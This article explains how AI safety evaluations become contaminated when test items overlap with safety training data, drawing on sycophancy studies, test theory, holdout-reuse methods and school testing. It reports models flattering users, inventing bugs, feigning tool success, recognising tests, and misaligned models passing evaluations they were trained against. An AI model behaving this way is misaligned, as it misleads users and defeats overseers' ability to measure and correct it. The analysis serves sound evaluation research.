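# Keeping AI safety test questions separate from safety training data

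## How safety tests and safety training come from the same list of failures

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to produce more text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Before releasing a new model, the developer usually tests whether it deceives people, flatters them, or helps them commit crimes. The developer also trains the model to avoid these behaviors. Testing and training therefore cover the same behaviors, and the same people often write the material for both, using the same documents and software. When the training material closely resembles the test, a good result may show only that the model has learned to handle that kind of question. Teachers call a version of this problem teaching to the test. Machine-learning researchers call it contamination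 when test material gets into a model's training data.

### What a safety test consists of

A behavioral safety test puts a model in a situation, records its response and scores it. These tests often target sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes five sycophancy tests. Four are synthetic, which in this field normally means that a language model wrote the prompts. People wrote the fifth, a smaller test that covers conversations with users who have severe mental illness or delusional beliefs.

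The situations come from things language models had done. Models had praised obviously terrible business ideas, responded enthusiastically to the suggestion that we all live in the Matrix, and invented errors in correct code because a user mistakenly asked for debugging. The model answers each prompt in the suite once, and the score is the rate of sycophantic responses. Sonnet 4.5 had a significantly lower rate than earlier Claude models on both the synthetic tests and the hand-written one.

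Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests, has names for the parts of such a suite. An item is one prompt together with its scoring rule, such as a request to debug correct code and the rule that inventing an error counts as sycophancy. An item bank is the stock of items from which a tester draws a particular test. The domain is the whole range of situations to which the score should apply, which here means every conversation in which a user would welcome something untrue. A model's answer to a single item, such as the Matrix prompt, matters only as evidence of how it behaves across the domain.

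The choice of test items within a domain can give very different pictures of the same model. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes two sycophancy tests of its 4.5 models. In the first, one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the conversation. The new models scored 70 to 85 percent lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. The second test gave them real conversations in which an older Claude model might already have been sycophantic, and measured how often they changed course. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately 10 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 37 percent. Recovering in the middle of a conversation is harder than starting well, and Anthropic says it had deliberately reduced Opus 4.5's tendency to push back.

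### From a noticed failure to a test and a training set

Developers use two main methods to change a model's behavior after its initial, general training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Reinforcement learning requires a situation and a scoring rule, and a test item contains both, so any automatically scored test item becomes a training task if someone uses its scores to adjust the model.

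OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in 2025 shows how a failure in a released model can lead to new safety tests. In late April the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's follow-up account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release, and then added tests specifically for sycophancy.

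The same discovery also led to changes in training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists next steps that include training the model away from sycophancy and running further evaluations based on the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff had scored the model's responses in conversations representative of real use for sycophancy and used that score as a reward in training. The test measured the same failure on a fixed set of messages that also resembled real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In this case there was also evidence from outside the test, as early measurements on live traffic showed sycophancy falling by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones.

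A category of failure soon gets a written definition, which can be used for both training and testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, called taxonomies, to conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI says these guides "help us teach the model to respond more appropriately and track its performance". Some of the same people also work on both training and testing. More than 170 clinicians supported the work, and their tasks included writing ideal responses to prompts and rating the responses of different models.

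Developers have good reasons to draw tests and training from the same list of failures. A developer who has tried to fix a failure has to test for that same failure to learn whether the fix worked. Tests built from known failures are also efficient. For example, Anthropic built one test of cheating on programming tasks from training problems on which earlier Claude models had often cheated. Using the same source also saves effort, because once a team has instructed a language model to write a thousand sycophancy scenarios, generating a thousand more takes little extra work, and the obvious choice is to train on some and test on the rest.

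### Five degrees of overlap

How much this matters depends on what the training data and the test have in common. The table shows one test item, in which a user asks a model to find the bug in correct code, and an invented training example for each degree of similarity to it.

| Degree of overlap | What training and test share | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical item | The prompt itself | The same code with the same request |
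| Paraphrase | The content, in other words | The same code with its variables renamed and the request reworded |
| Shared template or generator | The form of the situation | A different correct program in the same kind of request |
| Shared category | The failure | A user who wants praise for a terrible business plan |
| Shared general principle | A broad norm, here honesty | A search tool that breaks, so that the model must admit it found nothing |

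The clearest recent cases of identical items and paraphrases come from tests of reasoning and programming. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5 percent of the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. They also found that about 76 percent of the test items in CodeForces, a set of programming problems, had at least one counterpart in the training data that posed the same task in different words or a larger task that included it.

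Developers try to prevent this by decontamination, which means searching the training data for test items and removing any matches. The search usually compares strings of characters or words, so it misses reworded items. The best single method that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed only 6.5 percent of the reworded pairs they had confirmed. It is also hard to distinguish a paraphrase from content that is only related. *DCR* (2025), a method for measuring contamination, uses a four-level scale that counts closely related content as contamination. On that scale, a training sentence reporting that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election contaminates a test sentence naming Donald Trump as the 47th president.

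Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify exposure by whether keeping the test out of the training data would have prevented it. They count copied and paraphrased items as direct contamination because it would have. They treat a new item built from an old template as a separate type, because keeping the test secret doesn't prevent that exposure. A developer can withhold every test item and still train on thousands of others built from the same template.

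Safety tests and safety training often share templates. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Google's Gemma and Gemini models on multiple-choice questions to which they had added a user's preference for a wrong answer. They then measured sycophancy with the same trick, adding a user's suggested answer to questions from a different collection. Anthropic reports that one group of honeypot scenarios, which are test situations that tempt a model to misbehave, came "from a distribution very similar to ones we used in training".

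The GPT-5 deception tests allow a rough comparison between tests that share set-ups with the model's training and one that outside researchers built. OpenAI trained the reasoning version of the model on tasks with disabled tools and on requests with missing content, such as a question about an absent image, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the job. Two of the tests used the same set-ups. With broken browsing tools, the rate of deceptive responses fell from 0.61 for o3, the previous reasoning model, to 0.11 for the new one. With missing images, it fell from 0.87 to 0.09. On AbstentionBench, the outside researchers' collection of unanswerable questions, the rate of correctly declining to answer rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. The tests differ in difficulty and in what they count, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the shared set-ups, but it does show how much the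 apparent size of an improvement can depend on the test.

When tests and training share only a category of failure, the form of the questions differs too. Anthropic's hand-written set about delusional users is an example, since the company also trains its models against sycophancy but people wrote these prompts separately from the synthetic ones. Researchers have long hoped to teach models a general principle, which would apply even more widely. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to teach models that the truth of a claim does not depend on the user's opinion. The training data consisted of claims about ordinary language tasks, such as whether a film review is positive, each with an invented professor who agreed or disagreed. Afterwards the larger models almost always rejected absurd sums like 1 +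 1 = 956446, even when the user endorsed them, although the training had contained no arithmetic. However, the test prompts also had a professor, an opinion and a choice between "Agree" and "Disagree", so the models may have learned either the general rule or just how to answer prompts in that format.

Safety training is meant to teach the same principles that safety tests measure. Angulo and colleagues point out that earlier access to information is harmless in itself, but becomes contamination when it lets a system reach the score without using the ability that the score is supposed to show. If a model learns honesty from training examples about broken search tools and then tells a user that a business plan is bad, it earns its score by being honest, just as a pupil who learned to read from one set of books can fairly take a reading test on another. But if the model has already seen the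 test item with the approved response, it can get the same score by recall, and its answer is then no evidence of how it would behave in any other conversation.

The disagreement is about the degrees in between. A developer can fairly defend training on a whole category, because real users ask for opinions on business plans and benefit from better answers. This defense has a weakness, because any list of categories is finite and can miss failures. In April 2025, for example, the tests that OpenAI's models had to pass before release did not include one for sycophancy.

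### Exposure, inflation and models that notice the test

Examiners use "exposure" to mean the number of times examinees have seen a test item. For a model, a better definition is how often the item has informed training or the choice of a model. If a team tests ten versions and releases the one with the lowest sycophancy score, for example, the test items have shaped the product even though none of them entered the training data.

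The traditional remedy for exposure is to use parallel forms, which are different sets of items built to measure the same thing equally well, so that their scores are interchangeable. Without a fresh form, testers may miss score inflation, a rise in test scores larger than the real improvement across the domain. Both ideas are formally defined in measurement theory.

OpenAI's published figures for sensitive conversations show why it is hard to tell from results whether test scores are inflated. On the company's test of conversations about psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27 to 92 percent, so failures fell by 89 percent. In live traffic, they fell by an estimated 65 percent. For suicide and self-harm, failures fell by 61 percent on the test and an estimated 65 percent in traffic, so the test did not overstate the estimated improvement in traffic. The gap for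 psychosis and mania might not come from inflation either, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw bad responses, and improvement on hard cases need not match improvement on ordinary ones.

Training on material that closely resembles a test may also encourage evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. Anthropic suspected this had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. During one clumsy test of political sycophancy, the model objected that the user had now reversed a strongly held opinion for the third time, and that this looked like a test. Angulo and colleagues leave evaluation awareness out of their classification because it carries no information about the answers. But a model that has seen a template hundreds of times in training may have learned to recognize it, and may behave well there without behaving the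 same way in a conversation that looks ordinary.

A safety test score is unreliable if the test items also appear in the training data, but it remains sound if the two share only a principle. Most safety tests fall between these cases because they share a template, a generator or a category with the training data. How much overlap can there be before a score is no longer evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere?

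## What a test score can tell you after training on the same categories

Educational testers have dealt with a version of this question since the early twentieth century, because pupils also prepare with material that resembles the test. Their theory distinguishes the score on a particular test from the wider ability or behavior the test is meant to measure. With that distinction, one can calculate how misleading a score becomes when training has covered only the categories on the test.

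### True scores and parallel forms

Classical test theory begins with the observation that a person who takes the same test twice rarely gets exactly the same score. The theory treats an observed score, X, as the sum of a true score, T, and a random error, E:

X = T + E

*Bias and precision in true-score estimation* (Van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) defines the true score as the average a person would get over repeated administrations of the test under identical circumstances. Errors are deviations from that average, so they average zero. With a language model, a tester can actually repeat the test many times. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so the same model may tell a user that their code is correct in one run and invent an error in the next. Its true score on a sycophancy test is the failure rate it would approach over a very large number of runs.

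*Part II*, a paper on the reliability of test scores, explains that a true score belongs to one individual, one test and one set of conditions (Sijtsma and Pfadt, 2021). The word "true" can therefore mislead, because a model can have a true failure rate of 3 percent on a test and fail much more often in ordinary use. Running the same items again will only bring the average closer to 3 percent.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from differences in true scores. If the scores of a group of models have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points and the test has a reliability of 0.91, the typical random error in one score is 10 × √(1 − 0.91), or 3 points.

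Reliability is also the correlation between scores on two parallel forms. Sijtsma and Pfadt, following a 1968 textbook by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, call two tests parallel when they meet two conditions:

1. Every individual has the same true score on both tests.
2. Scores on the two tests have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation) across the group.

Treating the tests as repetitions of one measurement also requires independence, meaning that taking one test does not change a person's expected score on the other. People tend to violate this requirement because they remember questions. A language model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one fresh conversation to the next, so a tester can give it the same item a thousand times without changing its expected score. Using the results to train the model ends this independence.

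The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a report on linking educational tests, lists equal correlations with other measures as a further property of parallel forms. Real tests only approximate these properties. Lord wrote in *Nominally and Rigorously Parallel Test Forms* (1964) that forms used interchangeably will not be rigorously parallel, despite efforts to make them so. Psychometricians therefore also work with looser relations. Two forms are essentially tau-equivalent if everyone's true scores on them differ by the same constant, such as 5 points when one form is harder. They are congeneric if converting one true score to the other takes a multiplication as well as an addition. A constant difference doesn't affect the ranking when a developer tests several models on a single form. But a developer who tests the old model on the easier form and the new model on the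 harder one could miss a real improvement of 5 points.

Safety training can break the condition that true scores match for every individual. Suppose a developer has one set of sycophancy items about debugging correct code and another about terrible business plans. Every model it has built so far fails equally often on both, so the sets look like parallel forms. The developer then trains its next model on thousands of debugging examples, and that model fails on 3 percent of the debugging items and 30 percent of the business plans. The forms are not parallel for this model, and no check on the earlier models could have revealed this. The developer therefore has to show again that its forms are interchangeable each time it changes its training data.

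A developer also usually cares about the items only as a sample of the domain they represent. The *Assessment Glossary* from the National Council on Measurement in Education, a professional body for testing specialists, describes domain sampling as the systematic selection of items to represent the total set that measures a domain. If a tester picks n items at random from the whole domain, the failure rate on them differs from the domain's rate only by chance, typically by about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the domain's failure rate. With a failure rate of 10 percent and 200 items, that is 2.1 percentage points.

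Adding items reduces this chance error, but not the error from leaving out part of the domain, which NCME calls construct underrepresentation. That error is systematic, meaning it pushes the score in the same direction every time.

### The arithmetic of score inflation

Suppose that sycophancy comes up in ten situations, all equally common, and that a developer's list of known failures contains four of them. The developer writes both its training data and its test from the list. Before training, the model fails 30 percent of the time in all ten situations. After training, it fails 3 percent of the time in the four on the list and still fails 30 percent of the time in the other six. Its failure rate across the whole domain is

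0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 30% = 1.2% + 18% = 19.2%.

The result of a test depends entirely on which situations it covers:

| Test | Situations covered | Failures before training | Failures after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source test | The four on the list | 30% | 3% |
| Test of the whole domain | All ten | 30% | 19.2% |
| Test of the rest | The six not on the list | 30% | 30% |

Failures fall by 27 percentage points on the same-source test but by 10.8 points across the domain, so the score inflation is 16.2 points. In relative terms, the developer would report removing 90 percent of sycophantic responses when it had actually removed 36 percent.

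New items don't help if they come from the same four situations. The developer could write a second test of debugging requests and business plans that shares no wording with the first, and the model would still fail 3 percent of the items. A longer test would make the developer surer of the wrong figure. With 1,000 items, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 4 percent, even though the real rate was more than six times the measured 3 percent.

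The calculation works for any amount of overlap. Let c be the share of the domain that both the training and the test cover, g the fall in the failure rate there, and h the fall in the rest of the domain. Then

real improvement = c × g + (1 − c) × h

score inflation = (1 − c) × (g − h)

There is no inflation if the training and the test cover the whole domain (c = 1), or if training helps just as much in situations it didn't include (h = g). The example uses the pessimistic assumption that h is zero. If the model had improved half as much in the other six situations, its failure rate there would be 16.5 percent, the domain rate would be 11.1 percent and the inflation would be 8.1 points. The dispute over training on a whole category is therefore largely about the size of h. In schools, scores have risen without matching gains in learning, which is what a small h would produce. For language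 models, researchers have to measure h by training a model on situations close to those in a test and then testing it on other situations.

The domain rate also depends on the assumption that the situations are equally common. If the four on the list made up 80 percent of real sycophantic conversations, the rate would be 8.4 percent. A list drawn from users' complaints may well cover the most common situations first, and then the average user would see more of the improvement than if all ten were equally common. But for some failures the rare cases matter most. A model that gives bad advice only to users who are losing touch with reality could have a very low average failure rate and still do serious harm.

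An audit test, which nobody has prepared for, would quickly expose the inflation. On 200 items spread evenly over the ten situations, the model would fail about 38 times, compared with 6 times on 200 items from the same-source test. Writing an audit test is difficult in practice because someone has to think of the other six situations, and the developer would probably have listed them if it had known about them.

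### Rejecting models that fail and training models to pass

Instead of training on material like the test, a developer could keep that material out of training and use the test only to decide which models to discard. In March 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott argued that the two approaches have very different effects, even though both favor models that pass.

In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that really has the aims its developers intend. Most of the ideas are bad, and only 10 percent of the resulting models are aligned. The developer also has a fairly good test, which 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. Suppose the developer trains each model without using the test, then tests it and discards it if it fails. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned,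 and 9 of those pass too. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, so the test raises the developer's chance of ending up with an aligned model from 10 to 50 percent. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to evade, so that a tiny change to the internal settings of a misaligned model that fails would let it pass while remaining misaligned. Training adjusts those settings to reduce the penalty and will probably find this change. Nearly every model then passes, so a pass leaves the chance that the model is aligned at 10 percent.

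He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Both test whether someone can translate "I want a million pounds". Alice asks strangers in the street, and the first person who succeeds does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize. The first person to read it has ChatGPT translate the sentence and collects the money.

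The 50 percent figure follows mathematically from the assumptions, but the 10 percent figure is a judgment about what training software would do, and MacDermott presents it as one. He also accepts that the starting figures may be too generous. If only 1 percent of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, then rejecting models that fail leaves a 2 percent chance that the chosen model is aligned.

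The most doubtful assumption is that every training idea has its own independent 10 percent chance of working. A developer's ideas tend to come from the same people and rest on the same theories, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that all the ideas work and a 90 percent chance that none do. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still only 50 percent. If the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is 10 percent. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1 percent. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will always end up with a model that passes, so the pass is uninformative without the number of failures before it, which changes the estimate a great deal. A developer that reports a passing score should therefore also report how many models it tested.

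The argument also assumes that the developer learns nothing from a failure except to try another idea. Real developers read the failed responses and look for the cause. If a model fails on requests to debug correct code and the team responds by writing debugging examples for the next training run, the team has trained on the test by hand. MacDermott concedes that developers have some room to overfit, or adapt to the quirks of the particular test, because they use the scores of earlier ideas to choose later ones and usually want the highest score they can get. He thinks that in practice this does much less damage than training on the test.

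Several tests can help a lot, but only if their mistakes are independent. If a model passes a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, the chance that the model is aligned rises from 50 to 90 percent. If the second test is based on the same list of failures as the first, the 9 misaligned models that passed the first may all pass again, which would leave the chance at 50 percent.

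One reply to MacDermott is that a developer has many proxies for alignment, meaning measurable stand-ins for it, and that some of them do more good in training. A good deal of ordinary training already rewards behavior that goes along with alignment, such as honest answers, so there was never a training process free of proxies to protect. The reply uses Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

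Training on a proxy can change both the odds before the test and the ratio by which a pass multiplies them. In MacDermott's example, it lowers the ratio from 9 to 1 and leaves the odds before the test unchanged. But suppose that rewarding honest answers early in training made 60 percent of models aligned and taught all the others to pass. The developer would then have a 60 percent chance of an aligned model, compared with 50 percent from rejecting models that failed, even though the test would be worthless. A company that can afford only one large training run cannot discard four or five models, so it may care more about improving the first one than about keeping the test accurate.

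The reply proposes deciding for each proxy whether to train on it or keep it out of training, and using good tests on trial runs to find out which training ideas work. For example, if the proxy is how few mistakes a model confesses to, a mostly aligned model that makes small mistakes and admits them would do badly, while a misaligned model that never admits anything would do well. Training on this proxy could therefore reduce the share of aligned models.

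Both sides can be right about different tests. Nobody has measured the share of aligned models or how easily a misaligned one could evade a given test, so the 50 and 60 percent figures don't describe any actual model. The argument for holding back some tests is better supported than either figure, because without them a developer has no good way to tell whether training improved the model's behavior or only its test results. In the example with ten situations, a developer could train several candidate models without any material on the four listed situations and keep the one that did best on them. If models that do well on those four also tend to do well on the other six, perhaps because they are more honest in general, the chosen model will probably be better across the domain. Training directly on the four can raise the score without making the model more honest in general, so the score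 no longer predicts how it will do on the other six.

### How repeated selection wears out a test

Using a test to choose which model to release also makes the chosen model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different stages of training, and tests each on 200 items. If every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 10 percent, each will fail on 20 items on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 due to chance. The best of the 20 will typically fail on only 12 or 13. If the developer releases that one, its measured failure rate will be about 6 percent, but its expected failure rate on 200 fresh items will still be 10 percent.

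The effect grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the number of items. The best of 100 checkpoints would score about 5 percent. With 2,000 items, the best of 20 would score just under 9 percent. The example assumes that luck affects each checkpoint's answers independently. Checkpoints from a single training run often get the same items wrong, so their scores differ less and luck contributes less to the best score.

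There is an old correction for this kind of luck. Van der Ark and colleagues describe a method named after Truman Kelley, which moves each score toward the group's average:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

In the example, the checkpoints differ only by chance, so the reliability is zero and the method gives every checkpoint the group average, which will be close to 10 percent. When the checkpoints really do differ, the correction can be badly biased for extreme true scores, so it would make an exceptionally good checkpoint look closer to average than it was.

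If the developer chooses all its models before seeing any results, statisticians can say how many items it needs. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard formula. For k models and n items, the chance that any measured failure rate is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

To be 95 percent sure that all 20 scores are within 2 percentage points of their true values, the developer would need about 8,400 items. For 2,000 models it would need about 14,100, less than twice as many, because the number of items needed grows only logarithmically with the number of models.

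That formula no longer applies when earlier results influence which models come later. Statisticians call this process adaptive, and almost all model development works this way. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the danger with a simulation. They created 20,000 records, each with random values for 10,000 variables and a label set by a simulated coin toss. They split the records evenly into a training set and a holdout set, which is kept out of training to check the result. A simulated analyst found the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a rule for predicting the label. The rule was right for more than 63 percent of the holdout set, even though no rule could do better than 50 percent on new data, because the labels were random.

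The analyst used the holdout only to check which variables looked promising, and never trained on it in the usual sense. A safety team does something similar if it tries many small changes to its training data and keeps those that improve the held-out score. Even if each decision is reasonable, part of the final model's score comes from chance features of those particular test items.

### The reusable holdout

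The simplest remedy is a fresh set of items for every round of decisions. Dwork and colleagues wanted a way to keep using the same holdout, and their solution is to control how much the analyst learns from it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout. For a safety test it would work as follows:

1. The developer asks for a model's failure rate, and the algorithm calculates it on the training items and on the holdout items.
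2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some random noise, the developer gets the rate on the training items. It learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the developer gets the holdout rate with random noise added, and a budget goes down by one. The algorithm also draws new noise for the threshold.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

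The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here it limits how much any single test item can influence the answers, so the developer cannot tailor a model to the quirks of individual items.

Dwork and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure. Suppose the developer asks m questions, has a budget of B, and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth except with probability β. This works, for as long as the budget lasts, if the number of holdout items is at least of the order of

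(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The expression before the multiplication sign is roughly the number of items the developer would need if it had fixed all m questions in advance. The factor after the sign accounts for letting the developer choose questions based on earlier answers. Since m appears only inside logarithms, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of items, provided that the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of items. With the settings in the proof, a question uses up budget only if the training items give an answer that is wrong by more than τ/2.

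This result is strong in theory, but the formula leaves out large constants. For 100 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5 percent chance of error, the full version in the proof requires about 55 million items. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their simulation than the proof specifies, and a holdout of 10,000 records, and the algorithm still prevented the false 63 percent. A safety team with a few hundred items could use the idea of limiting feedback, but it could not claim the mathematical guarantee.

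The budget would also be a problem for safety tests. In the ten-situation example, the model fails on 3 percent of its training items and 19.2 percent of items from the whole domain. Disagreements like this use up the budget, so a developer whose training data covered only part of the domain would soon run out of answers.

Dwork and colleagues offer a simpler method, SparseValidate, for questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a model's failure rate is above a limit. Ten yes-or-no answers can form at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences, so they can raise the probability of a misleading result on the next question by a factor of at most 1,024. With enough test items, the original probability is so small that the product is still small. SparseValidate limits both the total number of questions and the number of failures reported, which further reduces the number of possible sequences.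 This gives developers a reason to have whoever holds the test report only a pass or a fail.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt studied the narrower problem of public leaderboards in prediction competitions, such as those on Kaggle. Participants repeatedly submit predictions, and the leaderboard shows how well they did on answers that the organizers keep hidden. Participants can adapt their entries to the leaderboard until they score better there than on other data. Blum and Hardt observed that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far, and they designed the Ladder to provide only that. It compares each new entry's error rate with the best published rate. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, the participant sees the old best rate again and doesn't learn how close the new entry came.

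Suppose the first of the 20 equally good checkpoints has a published failure rate of 10 percent and the step is 5 percentage points. A later checkpoint has to fail on fewer than 10 of the 200 items to change the published figure. The chance that any of the other 19 does so by luck is about 6 or 7 percent, so the developer will most likely still see the correct figure of 10 percent at the end. But the Ladder would also hide a real improvement from 10 to 7 percent. A smaller step would let through more real improvements, but also more lucky results.

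After k entries scored on n items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than about √(log k/n). An ordinary leaderboard that publishes every score precisely can be wrong by about √(k/n), which grows much faster as entries accumulate. They demonstrate this with an attack that requires no skill at prediction. The attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The result scores well on the leaderboard but does no better than guessing on other data. In their simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, this attack quickly made the ordinary leaderboard inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

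Real participants overfitted much less. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 usable entries from 200 teams and 3,600 answers behind the public leaderboard. The original competition had little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their previous best already behave much as the Ladder would make them. This supports MacDermott's view that using a test for selection does fairly little to distort its scores, at least when the test has thousands of items and nobody is trying to exploit them.

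In that rerun and in the simulation, Blum and Hardt used a version that calculates the step from the data, so an organizer doesn't have to choose one. It publishes a new score if the improvement is larger than the typical chance difference between the two entries. They call the statistical test behind this rule mainly heuristic, because entries that depend on earlier scores violate its assumptions.

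The simplest version of the Ladder records each participant's best score separately, which assumes that nobody uses several accounts. If people do, keeping the error within ε requires a number of test items roughly proportional to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). If ten teams at one company query the same safety test separately and then share their results, the test may need about ten times as many items. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter version that keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard and doesn't depend on people using only one account.

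The guarantees of Thresholdout and the Ladder require that the developer learn about the test only through the algorithm. Someone who reads the failed conversations learns far more than a noisy percentage, which breaks the guarantees. Kaggle could publish its test questions and hide only the answers because the answers were hard to guess. Most safety tests also have to keep their prompts secret, because anyone who sees, for example, a request to debug correct code in a sycophancy test knows the right response.

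Both methods also assume that the items are independent random draws from the population of cases the score is meant to describe. If a developer draws its holdout from the same four situations as its training data, Thresholdout will protect that holdout through any number of queries and correctly report a 3 percent failure rate for those situations, but the model's failure rate across the domain will still be 19.2 percent.

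## School test scores that rose without matching gains in learning

In 1988 John Cannell reported that almost every American state described its pupils as above average. This became known as the "Lake Wobegon effect", after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Schools were under growing pressure over test results, and researchers began to ask whether pupils had learned more or only become better at particular tests.

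To check whether higher scores reflected learning, researchers compared gains on high-stakes tests, whose results have consequences for pupils, teachers or schools, with gains on audit tests of the same subjects. Nobody assigned schools at random to face these consequences, so each study has to address other possible explanations for any gap between the two gains.

### A district that changed its test

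The most detailed early evidence comes from *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991). Daniel Koretz, then at the research organization RAND, also led or inspired much of the later research. The study covered third graders in a large, poor urban school district, which the researchers promised not to name. Many other districts had refused to take part, and one withdrew weeks before the testing because of the political risk.

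Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the study calls Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The table shows the math score of the median school in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for an American pupil in the seventh month of third grade, which is about when the district tested.

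| Year | Test | Median school's math score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C again, as an audit test | 3.8 |

In the district's own results, math appeared to have recovered from a bad year. But on Test C, the pupils of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. They did not necessarily know less math, because the 1986 pupils had presumably prepared for Test C and their scores may have been inflated too. Comparing the two tests in the same year avoids that problem. After an adjustment for Test C's older and easier norms, the median school scored about six months lower on Test C than on Test B. The gap varied widely between schools, and at one it was more than three years.

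The evidence was weaker in reading. Scores on Test C had also fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. Reading scores on Test B had risen by only one month since its introduction, so there was little gain to doubt.

The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but used different kinds of questions, including open-ended ones. Such questions are harder for most pupils, so the researchers used results from two other districts to put the scores on Test B's scale. Pupils still scored seven months lower in math and three months lower in reading than on Test B.

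### Teaching, reallocation and coaching

Koretz distinguishes several things teachers do to raise scores, which have very different effects on what a score means. Consider an invented question of a common kind:

*A rectangle is 8 centimeters long and 5 centimeters wide. What is its perimeter? (A) 13 cm (B) 26 cm (C) 40 cm (D) 80 cm*

A teacher can raise scores by teaching the subject better. Pupils then understand that a perimeter is the distance around a shape, and they answer B. They could also work out how much fence an L-shaped garden needs, so the higher score reflects knowledge they can use elsewhere.

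A teacher can also shift time toward tested content, which Koretz calls reallocation. Suppose the test includes perimeter every year but never volume, so the teacher moves two weeks of lessons from volume to perimeter. The pupils do get better at perimeter, but they know less about volume, and the score is supposed to describe their math as a whole. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz compares a test to a political poll, which also uses a small sample to measure something larger. A candidate who found out which thousand people were in the poll and visited only them would do very well in the poll but gain few votes.

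Reallocation can inflate scores more than training did in the sycophancy example, where the model stayed the same in situations its training had left out. A school day has a fixed length, so extra time on tested topics leaves less for untested ones, and pupils may get worse at those. If the tested topics make up 60 percent of a course, and pupils gain 10 points on those and lose 5 on the rest, their real improvement is 4 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5), but the test shows a gain of 10.

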